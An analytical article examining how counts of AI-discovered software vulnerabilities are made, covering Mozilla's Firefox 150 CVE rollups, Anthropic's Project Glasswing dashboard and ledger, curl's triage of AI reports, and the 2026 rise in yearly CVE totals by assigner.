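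The three records that credit Anthropic are not part of the 271. Anthropic's security researchers had reported those bugs to Mozilla a couple of months earlier, and Mozilla gave each its own record, as it normally does for outside reports.

Mozilla's advisory now has 43 records. The two additions, CVE-2026-7321 and CVE-2026-8091, credit Mozilla's own fuzzing team, so Mozilla doesn't put every bug it finds internally in a rollup. The total is still 354 bugs if Mozilla split these two from a rollup, or 356 if they weren't in the earlier count.

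Other browser makers might have published a different number of records for the same bugs. Mozilla points out that some create no CVE identifiers for bugs they find themselves. Under that policy, the original advisory would have had 38 records, compared with 354 if each bug had its own record. A difference in CVE counts between two browsers could therefore reflect their makers' policies more than their security.

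The counting unit also affects how serious the release looks. Mozilla rates 12 of the 41 records (29%) as high impact, including all three rollups and nine individual records. At least 189 of the 354 bugs (53%) are high impact, including the nine bugs with their own high-impact records and 180 of those found with Mythos Preview.

Outsiders can check only part of the total of 271, so it rests mainly on Mozilla's own account. The public record for the largest rollup links to 53 bug numbers, about a third of the 154 that Mozilla reports, and Mozilla's account doesn't explain the difference. Mozilla also made twelve of its bug reports public as examples. None of them is among the 53, although they could belong to the other two rollups or to another release.

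### The other 41

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases. By coincidence, this total also includes a group of 41.

| How the bug was found | Bugs |
|---|---|
| With Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reported from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| With Mythos Preview, fixed in another release | about 37 |
| With other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| With other techniques, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
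| Total | 423 |

Mozilla gives the last three groups as 111 bugs, split "roughly in third".

This table lists 41 bugs that outsiders reported. The original advisory also has 41 entries, but they are CVE records, and three of them are rollups of internal bugs. The two groups probably overlap. If all 38 individual records in the advisory came from outside reports, the other three bugs in the table were fixed in other April releases. Adding the 41 records to the 271 bugs would be wrong, because three of the records already include those bugs.

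About 308 bugs in the April total were found with Mythos Preview: 271 from Firefox 150 and about 37 from other releases.

### What the credits led people to believe

Before Mozilla explained its rollups in detail, some readers tried to judge the importance of the 271 bugs by the three credits. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred from this small number that many of the bugs were probably minor or fell below the threshold for a public CVE record.

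Mozilla's later breakdown doesn't support that inference. It rated 180 of the 271 bugs (66%) as high severity, 80 (30%) as moderate and 11 (4%) as low. The credits gave no evidence of severity, because bugs found by Mozilla's staff go into a rollup even if they are serious.

Mozilla rates a bug as high if normal behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A bug that would otherwise be high is moderate if it requires unusual and complicated steps from the victim. Low bugs, such as a safe crash, are far from harming users. A bug as serious as a high one is rated critical if it is already public or attackers are known to be using it.

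A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, went further and argued that the public records supported only three of the 271. It considered whether the rest could be in the rollups but rejected the idea because none of the rollups credited Anthropic. It suggested three other explanations:

- The 271 were reports that nobody had checked yet.
- They included flaws that attackers couldn't exploit.
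- They counted every place where the same mistake occurred.

The argument fails because a credit identifies whoever reported a bug and may not reveal the tool they used. All three rollups credit Brian Grinstead and Christian Holler, who helped write Mozilla's account of its work with Mythos Preview. In a comment under the blog post, a reader quoted a Mozilla developer as saying that Mozilla had found these bugs internally and grouped them.

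The post's second suggestion is harder to dismiss. Mozilla generally doesn't test whether a bug is exploitable. It looks for certain kinds of memory error and assumes an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort. Even a high-severity bug usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs websites in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. Attackers usually need to combine several bugs to escape the sandbox. The 271 are security bugs by Mozilla's standards, but the number of usable attacks they made possible could be much lower.

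Adding up credits across advisories can also count the same record more than once. Mozilla published five advisories on 21 April for Firefox, its long-term support versions and the email program Thunderbird. By flyingpenguin's count, they contain 3, 1, 2, 3 and 2 credits to Claude, a total of 11. But these products share much of their code, and a flaw in shared code gets only one CVE record, which can appear in several advisories. Flyingpenguin acknowledges that the 11 credits could belong to as few as three records.

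### Did the number of bugs rise twelvefold?

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Mythos Preview had found more than twelve times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Opus 4.6 had found 22 for Firefox 148, which Mozilla released in February. Mozilla's announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, gives the counts of 271 and 22 but doesn't calculate a ratio.

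The Firefox 148 advisory from Mozilla (2026) has 51 CVE records, and 22 of them credit Anthropic. Each of the 22 describes an individual flaw rather than a rollup of several. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* likewise describes them both as 22 CVEs and as "22 security-sensitive bugs". The 22 can therefore be compared with the 271 as a count of bugs, although only the 22 is also a count of CVE records.

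| | Firefox 148 (Opus 4.6) | Firefox 150 (Mythos Preview) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security bugs found with the model | 22 | 271 | 12.3 |
| High severity | 14 | 180 | 12.9 |
| Moderate severity | 7 | 80 | 11.4 |
| Low severity | 1 | 11 | 11.0 |
| Records crediting Anthropic | 22 | 3 | 0.14 |
| All records in the original advisory | 51 | 41 | 0.80 |

The rise is twelvefold when counted in bugs, and it is similar at every level of severity. High-severity bugs made up 64% of the total for Opus 4.6 and 66% for Mythos Preview, which suggests that Mozilla did not reach 271 by including more minor bugs.

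The number of records crediting Anthropic instead fell by 86%, mostly because Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 and reported the results to Mozilla, whereas Mozilla ran Mythos Preview itself. If Mozilla had found the 22 bugs internally and put them in its existing rollups, the Firefox 148 advisory would have had 29 records and no credits to Anthropic. If Anthropic had reported the 271 bugs and Mozilla had given each its own record, the Firefox 150 advisory would have had up to 312 records, with 274 crediting Anthropic.

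The larger number from the first search, 112, counts the unique reports that Anthropic submitted, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that 22 of them led to CVE records and roughly 90 concerned bugs that weren't security problems. Mozilla counted 90 other bugs in addition to the 22, which accounts for all 112 reports, whereas flyingpenguin's post attributes the ratio of 112 reports to 22 records partly to the removal of duplicates. The 271 are all security bugs, so they should be compared with the 22.

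### More than a change of model

Mozilla attributes the improvement in AI bug reports both to more capable models and to better ways of using them, so a twelvefold rise in bugs doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is twelve times as good at finding them. Anthropic's search with Opus 4.6 took two weeks and covered nearly 6,000 C++ files. After fixing the first bugs from that search, Mozilla built its own system, which runs many AI agents at once. Each agent looks for bugs in one file and writes tests to trigger them. The system also removes duplicates by comparing the results with known bugs.

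Opus 4.6 also found more than 22 bugs in total. Mozilla first tried its new system with that model and found what it calls "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities, but gives no number. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) mentions "dozens of additional vulnerabilities" after Anthropic's reports but doesn't break them down by model or method. If 30 of them came from Opus 4.6, its total would be 52, and 271 would be only about five times as many.

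The ratio could also understate the difference between the models, because Mythos Preview searched code from which Mozilla had already removed many of the bugs that Opus 4.6 could find. A fair comparison would run both models on the same version of Firefox, with the same tools and the same amount of computing. Neither company's account includes such a test.

Counting working attacks would be stricter than counting bugs. Ben Asher and colleagues also asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the bugs it had found. In several hundred attempts, it succeeded with only two, and the attacks worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections, including the sandbox. Mozilla doesn't report a comparable number for Mythos Preview, so the twelvefold rise in bugs found may not apply to attacks.

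### Monthly totals with one unit

Mozilla's chart of security fixes by month counts bugs from all sources and of every severity, so it avoids the change from CVE records to bugs. Willison (2026) gives the monthly values in a blog post with the same title as Mozilla's, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

| Month | Security bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 |
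| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

In 2025, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 bugs a month from all sources, for a total of 258. It fixed more than that in one release, counting only bugs found with Mythos Preview.

The chart's February total of 61 helps confirm that it counts bugs. Firefox 148 had 51 records, made up of 48 individual records and three rollups. The CVE Program's *Memory safety bugs fixed in Firefox 148 and Thunderbird 148* (2026) is a rollup that links to five bugs, and the rollup listed by INCIBE links to four. Without the third rollup, that makes 57 bugs, which is close to the chart's total and well above the number of records.

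By this measure, the number of fixes in April was about 20 times the 2025 average. Much of the increase came from Mythos Preview, but without the 271 bugs it found, the total would still have been 152, seven times the average. The 41 bugs reported from outside Mozilla alone were almost twice the 2025 average from all sources. Mozilla has noticed a significant increase in outside reports, and some of those may also come from people using AI, as Anthropic's did.

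The chart counts fixes by when Mozilla released them, so some of the bugs fixed in April may have come from searches in February or March. The average from February to April was 187 fixes a month, about nine times the 2025 average.

Even with a consistent unit, the series doesn't measure how secure Firefox is. The total can rise because the code has more bugs or because Mozilla is searching harder, and the sudden rise after Mozilla began using AI points mainly to the search. Some of the bugs were very old. One had been in Firefox for 20 years, and fixing it added one to the total for 2026, although users had been exposed to it long before.

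Some security improvements barely affect the count of bug fixes because they prevent bugs instead of fixing them one by one. Outside researchers had found several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates that JavaScript objects use. Mozilla changed the browser's design to lock these templates by default, rather than fixing each escape separately. Its AI agents later tried to escape the sandbox this way and failed repeatedly.

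## Anthropic's open-source findings: from candidates to patches

Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for flaws. By 2 November 2026, they had logged 37,966 suspected flaws, and the projects' maintainers had released patches for 629. The company's figures support three different headlines, each describing a different group of findings: 94% of findings are valid, 12% of reported findings have a patch, and fewer than 2% of all findings have one.

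The open-source search is one part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. In the other part, partner organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. There were about 50 partners in May, and Anthropic has since given more organizations access. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can follow only the open-source search, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own flaws quietly.

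### What each stage counts

Anthropic (2026) publishes the counts on a dashboard. The table compares the November figures with those from May, when the dashboard opened.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | A distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any checks |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | A candidate that an outside security firm has examined |
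| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 | A reviewed finding that the firm considers real |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | A confirmed finding sent to the maintainers |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | A finding sent without outside review |
| Reported in total | 1,596 | 5,087 | Either kind of report |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | A report that the maintainers have responded to |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | A reported finding with a released fix |

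The stages don't form a single sequence, because findings reach maintainers in two ways. Some go first to one of six outside firms, which reproduces the problem, rates its severity and writes a report. Anthropic sends the others without that check, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for everything. In November, 63% of the reports had skipped outside review. Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, 1,862 (31%) had reached maintainers after review. The table's total of 5,087 reports includes the unreviewed ones, so it would be wrong to divide it by 6,009 and conclude that 85% of confirmed findings had reached maintainers.

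"Confirmed" is also a broad category. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers won't fix. A maintainer might, for example, decline to fix a bug that only someone with full control of the computer could trigger. Anthropic also holds back some confirmed findings because it can't report them fast enough. It doesn't break down the 4,147 confirmed findings that it reviewed but hasn't reported, so they could be mostly a backlog or mostly bugs not worth reporting.

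An acknowledgment is any response, including one that rejects the report. A patch counts even if the maintainers never replied to Anthropic, or if they fixed the bug because someone else reported it. Users may not have installed the fix.

### What the three percentages can support

| Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6,009 confirmed | 6,376 reviewed | 94.2% |
| 629 patched | 5,087 reported | 12.4% |
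| 629 patched | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |

The 94.2% measures how often an outside firm agrees that a finding is a real bug. It covers only 17% of the candidates and excludes the direct reports. Applying this rate to all 37,966 candidates would give about 35,800 real bugs, but the reviewed findings probably aren't typical, because Anthropic prioritizes findings with high or critical severity.

The 12.4% is the share of reports patched so far, not a final success rate, because the number of reports has more than tripled since May and many maintainers have had little time to respond. It also combines reviewed findings with direct reports, which may have very different outcomes. If all 629 patches were for reviewed findings, 34% of those findings would have a patch and none of the direct reports would.

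The 1.7% is the share of the models' output that has led to a fix. It is a weak measure of accuracy, because more than two thirds of the candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported. It can also stay flat while maintainers fix many more bugs. Between early September and November, patches rose by 49% and candidates by 45%, so the share only went from 1.61% to 1.66%.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Anthropic can add candidates much faster than people can assess them, so any percentage of all candidates depends heavily on how much code the models have searched recently.

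### Duplicates among Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic also keeps a ledger, a public list of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Most entries contain a hash instead of the details, which lets Anthropic prove later what it had found without helping attackers now. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the status of the 7,349 entries in November:

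| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The first and third rows add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087 reports. Most of the 5,276 entries in the first three rows are direct reports that no outside firm has checked, although Poireault describes all 5,276 as validated.

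In early September, the ledger had only two duplicates. Anthropic then found that many of its reports described the same bugs as its other reports, and it stopped counting these duplicates. As a result, the total fell from nearly 5,000 direct reports by 8 October, according to Poireault, to 3,225 on the November dashboard.

The figure of 3,225 is the better estimate of how many separate problems Anthropic reported directly, while nearly 5,000 better reflects the work Anthropic created, because somebody had to read each duplicate before recognizing it. If maintainers had received all 1,654 duplicates, the share of reports with a patch would be 9.3% rather than 12.4%.

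VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) interprets the duplicates differently, as evidence that other people found and fixed the bugs while Anthropic's reports were waiting. That does happen, but Anthropic's glossary lists findings that match an already known issue under "withdrawn". A "duplicate" in the ledger is a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings.

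### Why 733 identifiers are not 733 flaws

The November dashboard also counts 733 identifiers, made up of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices about flaws in projects on GitHub. A flaw often has both. For example, a memory bug in the network tool Wireshark has a CVE record (CVE-2026-15165) and an advisory, so it adds two to the total.

A single finding can also have two CVE records. Finding ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9, in the operating system FreeBSD, has CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386. Its title describes an attack that uses two faulty functions, one that handles terminals and one that manages memory, to give an ordinary user extra privileges. Anthropic logged the attack as one finding, but the CVE rules recommend separate records for flaws that developers can fix independently.

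Three findings in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, are harder to separate because they all link to the same three advisories. Two of the findings have one CVE record each, and the third, ANT-2026-RXYVE4DZ, has two. Together the findings have seven different identifiers, but adding up each finding's identifiers gives 13.

Findings with more than one CVE record are fairly rare. The dashboard lists 95 of the 230 CVE records, and these belong to 91 findings. Most of the overlap probably comes from findings with both a CVE record and an advisory. If no finding had more than one of each, the 733 identifiers would cover between 503 and 733 findings.

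The total isn't comparable with the figure from May either. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the original text as saying that 88 of the 97 patched findings had a CVE record or an advisory. Those 88 are all patched findings, while the 733 are identifiers, whether or not a patch exists. An increase from 88 to 733 would therefore combine real growth with two changes in what Anthropic counts.

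Counts of Anthropic's CVE records also depend on what counts as a link to the company. In April, VulnCheck found 75 records that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers and one that named Project Glasswing. By November, VulnCheck had attributed 442 records to Anthropic, nearly twice the dashboard's 230. VulnCheck also collects credits from other sources, so its total isn't limited to findings in the ledger.

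### The ten thousand vulnerabilities announced in May

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first progress report, gives a headline number of more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The opening attributes them to Anthropic and its partners, but a later passage attributes more than ten thousand to the partners alone. Cloudflare, one of the partners, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic doesn't explain how each partner checked its findings or rated their severity.

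The open-source scan has separate figures, which are easier to follow. Mythos Preview had logged 23,019 candidates in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these:

| Result | Findings | Share of those assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Real and still rated high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
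| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

Anthropic projected from this sample that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities even if Mythos Preview found nothing more:

$$6{,}202 \times \frac{1{,}094}{1{,}752} \approx 3{,}873$$

If the 1,752 had been a random sample of independent findings, the projection's 95% margin of error would be about 120 in either direction. The larger uncertainty is whether the other 4,450 findings are similar. If the firms started with the most convincing ones, a smaller share of the rest will be serious. If the rest were confirmed at half the rate, the total would be about 2,500. The projection also counts findings rather than distinct bugs, so removing duplicates would lower it further. Counting any serious bugs that Mythos Preview rated as medium or low would raise it.

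Press coverage sometimes combined the two parts. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* places the ten thousand flaws in 1,000 open-source projects and adds that only 97 had been patched, which implies a patch rate of about 1%. But Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source findings, and the 97 patches were 6% of those. For serious findings alone, the rate was 14%, or 75 of 530. Mozilla's 271 Firefox bugs, which the progress report cites as outside evidence, aren't among the 1,596 because Mozilla found them itself.

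The security expert Bruce Schneier found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was withholding details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, some projects release fixes without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. It also reported that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. This average can include only bugs that already have a patch, so it will tend to rise as maintainers fix the ones that take longer.

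### Does delayed publication explain the missing fixes?

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck makes the most detailed criticism. His company sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same posts. Cornelißen, whose own organization runs a smaller AI bug search, notes this commercial interest but found that VulnCheck had copied the individual figures correctly.

In September, Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's totals disagreed. The dashboard had 421 patched findings, while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The separate list of CVE records had 70 entries, compared with 82 in the ledger, and the list of GitHub advisories had 49, compared with 77.

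Garrity also objected that none of these lists added up to 421. That part of the criticism mixes units, because a list of identifiers needn't have the same length as a list of patched findings. The comparison of 421 with 202 is sounder, since both count findings with a fix. The gap has since grown:

| | May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
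| Fixed, according to the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Difference | 70 | 219 | 412 |

One possible explanation is that the ledger omits recent patches, because it may mark a finding as fixed only when Anthropic publishes the details. Anthropic delays publication to give users time to install the fix. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* quotes the policy that applied in 2026, under which Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the wait to 30 days for flaws reported from January 2027.

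In September, this delay could have explained much of the difference of 219. The dashboard had gained 324 patches since May, and if they had come at a steady pace, about 134 would have been less than 45 days old. If patches had come faster over the summer, the delay could have explained the whole difference.

By November, the delay could no longer explain the whole difference. The 421 patches from early September were all at least 55 days old, so their findings should have appeared as fixed, but only 217 findings did. That was 412 fewer than the 629 patches on the dashboard. The delay could explain the 208 patches added since September, but not the other 204. Some of the original 421 may have dropped out as duplicates, in which case more of the 629 are recent. But nearly half of the 421 would have to have dropped out for the delay to explain the whole difference.

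Other explanations are possible. Anthropic allows itself longer waits when a fix is hard to install or affects many users. It also updates the ledger in large batches and may not have processed every patch. Garrity suspects that the ledger is partly AI-written and poorly checked. The published figures can't show which of these is right.

The two counts differ in trend as well as total. VulnCheck's November post emphasizes that only 15 fixes had been added since September, a rise of 7%. On the dashboard, patches rose by 208, or 49%. The dashboard is the better guide to how many bugs maintainers have fixed, provided that Anthropic identifies patches correctly, while the ledger better shows how many of those fixes outsiders can check.

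### Serious according to whom?

A count of serious vulnerabilities also depends on who rates them. Garrity found that, among findings in the September ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Using the maintainers' ratings would lower the number of serious findings in this group by 44%.

The November dashboard seems to contradict this. It shows that Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. Claude rated 77% of the findings high or critical, and the firms rated 76% that way. The firms downgraded only 4% of Claude's 1,430 high or critical findings to medium or low.

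But the same comparison in May was much less favorable. The assessors downgraded 31% of the 1,587 findings that Mythos Preview had rated as serious and that proved to be real. A likely reason is selection. The November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting serious bugs. A finding that a firm downgrades is therefore less likely to enter the ledger, so the findings that do enter it show better agreement.

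The maintainers' ratings are also a selected sample, since most come from published advisories. Anthropic attributes the disagreement to project-specific rules that aren't available to Claude when it rates a bug. Anthropic's disclosure policy generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree. By that standard, the maintainers' lower count should be used wherever it exists.

### How five curl reports became one vulnerability

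In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and sent the project a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. "Confirmed" meant only that the model had checked its own work. According to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), the security team accepted one of the five as a low-severity vulnerability after several hours of work. Three were false positives that described documented behavior, and one was an ordinary bug.

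The scan therefore found five vulnerabilities by the model's count and one by the maintainers'. It also found about twenty bugs that the model didn't classify as vulnerabilities, with few false positives among them. Stenberg considered the report useful but saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than the AI tools curl had already used. Those tools had found more bugs, but they had searched the code first, when more easy bugs were left.

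In November, curl received a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects at their request. The results are in daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem in the code, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's 94.2% rate of valid findings by citing earlier results from the same batch, in which curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports weren't vulnerabilities. But Anthropic's rate covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it counts real bugs as valid even if a project doesn't regard them as a security threat. Many of the 36 ordinary bugs might therefore have counted as valid.

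Curl's developers and outside researchers have tested it more thoroughly than most projects. The maintainers had also recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier. The scanner hadn't exaggerated severity by much, since it rated 44 of the 45 as low and one as medium.

The maintainers had dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems by the time Stenberg wrote about them. The curl project creates one CVE record for each confirmed vulnerability. The same batch could therefore add 45 to a count of reports, about 30 to a count of patches and five to a count of CVE records.

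None of these counts reflects how much a flaw matters. An Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner also found CVE-2026-92392, which could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, although an attack would be difficult. It has one CVE record, the same as each of the five low-severity flaws.

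## Yearly CVE totals: more flaws or more records

By 21 November 2026, the public CVE catalogue had 100,928 records published that year, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. Most records describe flaws that were already in the software, and some describe flaws that another database had already listed, so the increase does not show that AI has doubled the number of software vulnerabilities, as has been claimed. Changes in who issues records can explain nearly all of the growth up to April 2026, but probably much less of the larger increase since then.

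### What Google counted

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) is a common source for the claim. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google counted 5,045 CVE disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. Because the unit is the CVE, a Mozilla rollup of 154 bugs counts once. Greig's *Google* (2026) refers to "distinct vulnerabilities" but doesn't explain how Google treats duplicate, merged or rejected records.

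Google's figures also differ from the number of records in the catalogue. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts every record by its publication date and gives 4,275 for January and 12,252 for August. By that count, disclosures nearly tripled. Google may have used a different source or a different date for each flaw.

CVE records have no standard tag for flaws found by AI, so Google uses its own category of "likely AI-discovered" vulnerabilities. Half of these let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other vulnerabilities. Google thinks this largely reflects where researchers point their AI agents. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, and Markovic both report such percentages but not the number of AI-discovered vulnerabilities, so their percentages alone don't show how much of the doubling came from AI.

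Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier shows when the growth happened. The table uses Epoch AI's counts.

| Month | Records in 2025 | Records in 2026 | Growth | Growth in high- and critical-severity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1% | 13% |
| April | 4,028 | 5,650 | 40% | 45% |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 113% | 204% |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 250% | 370% |
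| October | 4,235 | 17,004 | 302% | 394% |

January 2026 had almost the same number of records as January 2025, while October had four times as many as a year earlier. "Doubled" is about right for the year so far but understates the increase in recent months.

### The forecast of 66,000

In mid-2026, FIRST, an international association of security teams, updated its forecast for the year to roughly 66,000 CVE records, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The year's total passed that number in September. By 21 November, the total was 53% higher.

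*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) put the year's records 46% above the original forecast, but that figure depends on which forecast counts as the original. Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, used a February model that predicted 43,757 records for the year. *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the median forecast FIRST published in February was 59,427. The 20,293 records Gamblin counted through the end of April were only about 4% above an even pace toward that median.

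FIRST's February forecast had a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. The total in November was still inside it, but if records kept appearing at November's pace, the year would end at about 124,000, above the upper limit.

Other counts of the catalogue are similar. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had 100,222 records on 13 November and the website CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. The 2.6% gap is far too small to affect the conclusion that the total has doubled.

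### How the Linux kernel added thousands of records

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is an example of how a total can rise without any more flaws. In February 2024, the kernel project became a CVE Numbering Authority, an organization that assigns CVE records, and began issuing them for many ordinary bug fixes. Mondoo, a security company, counted 5,803 kernel records in 2025, which is 12% of Epoch AI's total for the year.

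The Linux kernel project issued no CVE records itself before 2024, although other organizations could issue them for kernel flaws. The number of new CVE records from all sources rose from 28,312 in 2023 to 47,801 in 2025. Kernel records could account for up to 30% of that increase, or less if there were already many of them in 2023.

Even the 2025 figure is uncertain. Gamblin counted 804 records from the kernel project in the first four months of that year, so the figure is right only if about 5,000 more came in the other eight. The two counts may also be based on different definitions of a kernel record.

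The kernel team issues a record whenever it is in doubt. Its reason is that "almost any bug might be exploitable to compromise the security of the kernel", and that this often isn't clear when developers fix the bug. sigma star's *Thoughts on Linux CNA’s Approach and the Resulting CVE Flood* (2024) looks at six examples and finds only one that seems particularly dangerous at first glance. Two of the six are separate records for the same mistake in two file systems. Another covers a fix for a graphics driver warning that attackers probably couldn't exploit by itself.

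Critics want the team to issue records only for security fixes. Extra records create more work because scanning tools flag every one that applies to a computer's kernel version, even if the computer doesn't use the faulty driver. Most kernel records also have no severity score (85% in 2025, according to Mondoo), which makes them hard to prioritize.

sigma star defends the policy as honest. A skilled attacker can combine several small bugs, and the kernel team doesn't know how each user has set up their system. Makers of proprietary software often do the opposite and avoid issuing a record unless a bug is clearly exploitable.

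### Growth by assigner up to April 2026

The kernel's policy change came too early to explain the rise in 2026. In the first four months of that year, the kernel project issued 218 more records than in the same months of 2025, only 5% of the total increase. The table combines Gamblin's figures for eight assigners with Epoch AI's totals, which come from the same catalogue.

| Assigner | January–April 2025 | January–April 2026 | Change |
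|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux kernel | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |
| All others | 7,740 | 8,334 | +594 |
| Total | 15,941 | 20,265 | +4,324 |

Without GitHub and VulnCheck, the total would have fallen by 15 records instead of rising by 27%. Gamblin attributes GitHub's increase to a larger team and a campaign to give CVE identifiers to flaws that previously had only a GitHub advisory. VulnCheck issues identifiers for flaws that no other assigner has claimed. Both organizations can add records for flaws that were already public.

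However, leaving out only the two assigners that grew most understates growth among the rest. Patchstack, which covers plugins for the website software WordPress, and MITRE, the nonprofit that helps run the CVE Program, issued 1,921 fewer records between them. The assigners other than these four issued 19% more records.

Counting advisories would also reduce the growth. If all of GitHub's 3,528 extra records belonged to existing advisories, counting them under the advisories' original dates would lower the growth from 27% to 5%. The real effect is probably smaller, because some records must describe new flaws. Gamblin doesn't say how many came from old advisories.

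Rejected and merged records barely changed the total for these months. Gamblin counted 20,293 records shortly after the end of April, and Epoch AI's November data has 20,265 for the same period, a net loss of 28 records, or 0.1%. Rejections could be more common among records from later months, when assigners had more reports to process.

### The larger increase since April

Gamblin's breakdown covers only a small part of the year's growth. From January to October, the catalogue gained 49,481 more records than in the same months of 2025, and 91% of that increase came after April. A full breakdown by assigner for those later months would best show whether the same explanations still apply.

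Gamblin's forecasts suggest that GitHub and VulnCheck don't account for most of the increase since April. He expected them to publish about 10,800 records in total from May to December. Even if they had published all of those by October, and none in the same months of 2025, they would account for less than a quarter of the increase. But his forecasts for these two assigners could be too low, as his forecast for the whole catalogue was.

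Records from the largest software makers are stronger evidence of new discoveries. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) covers only 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, and counts GitHub only for flaws in GitHub's own products. These limits exclude GitHub's campaign for old advisories and VulnCheck's records.

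In June, these organizations published about 1,500 records of high or critical severity, roughly three times the earlier monthly high of about 490, which Epoch AI had first put at about 440. Across all assigners, the June total for serious flaws was only 41% above the highest month before April. The increase was much steeper among large software makers, several of which had early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

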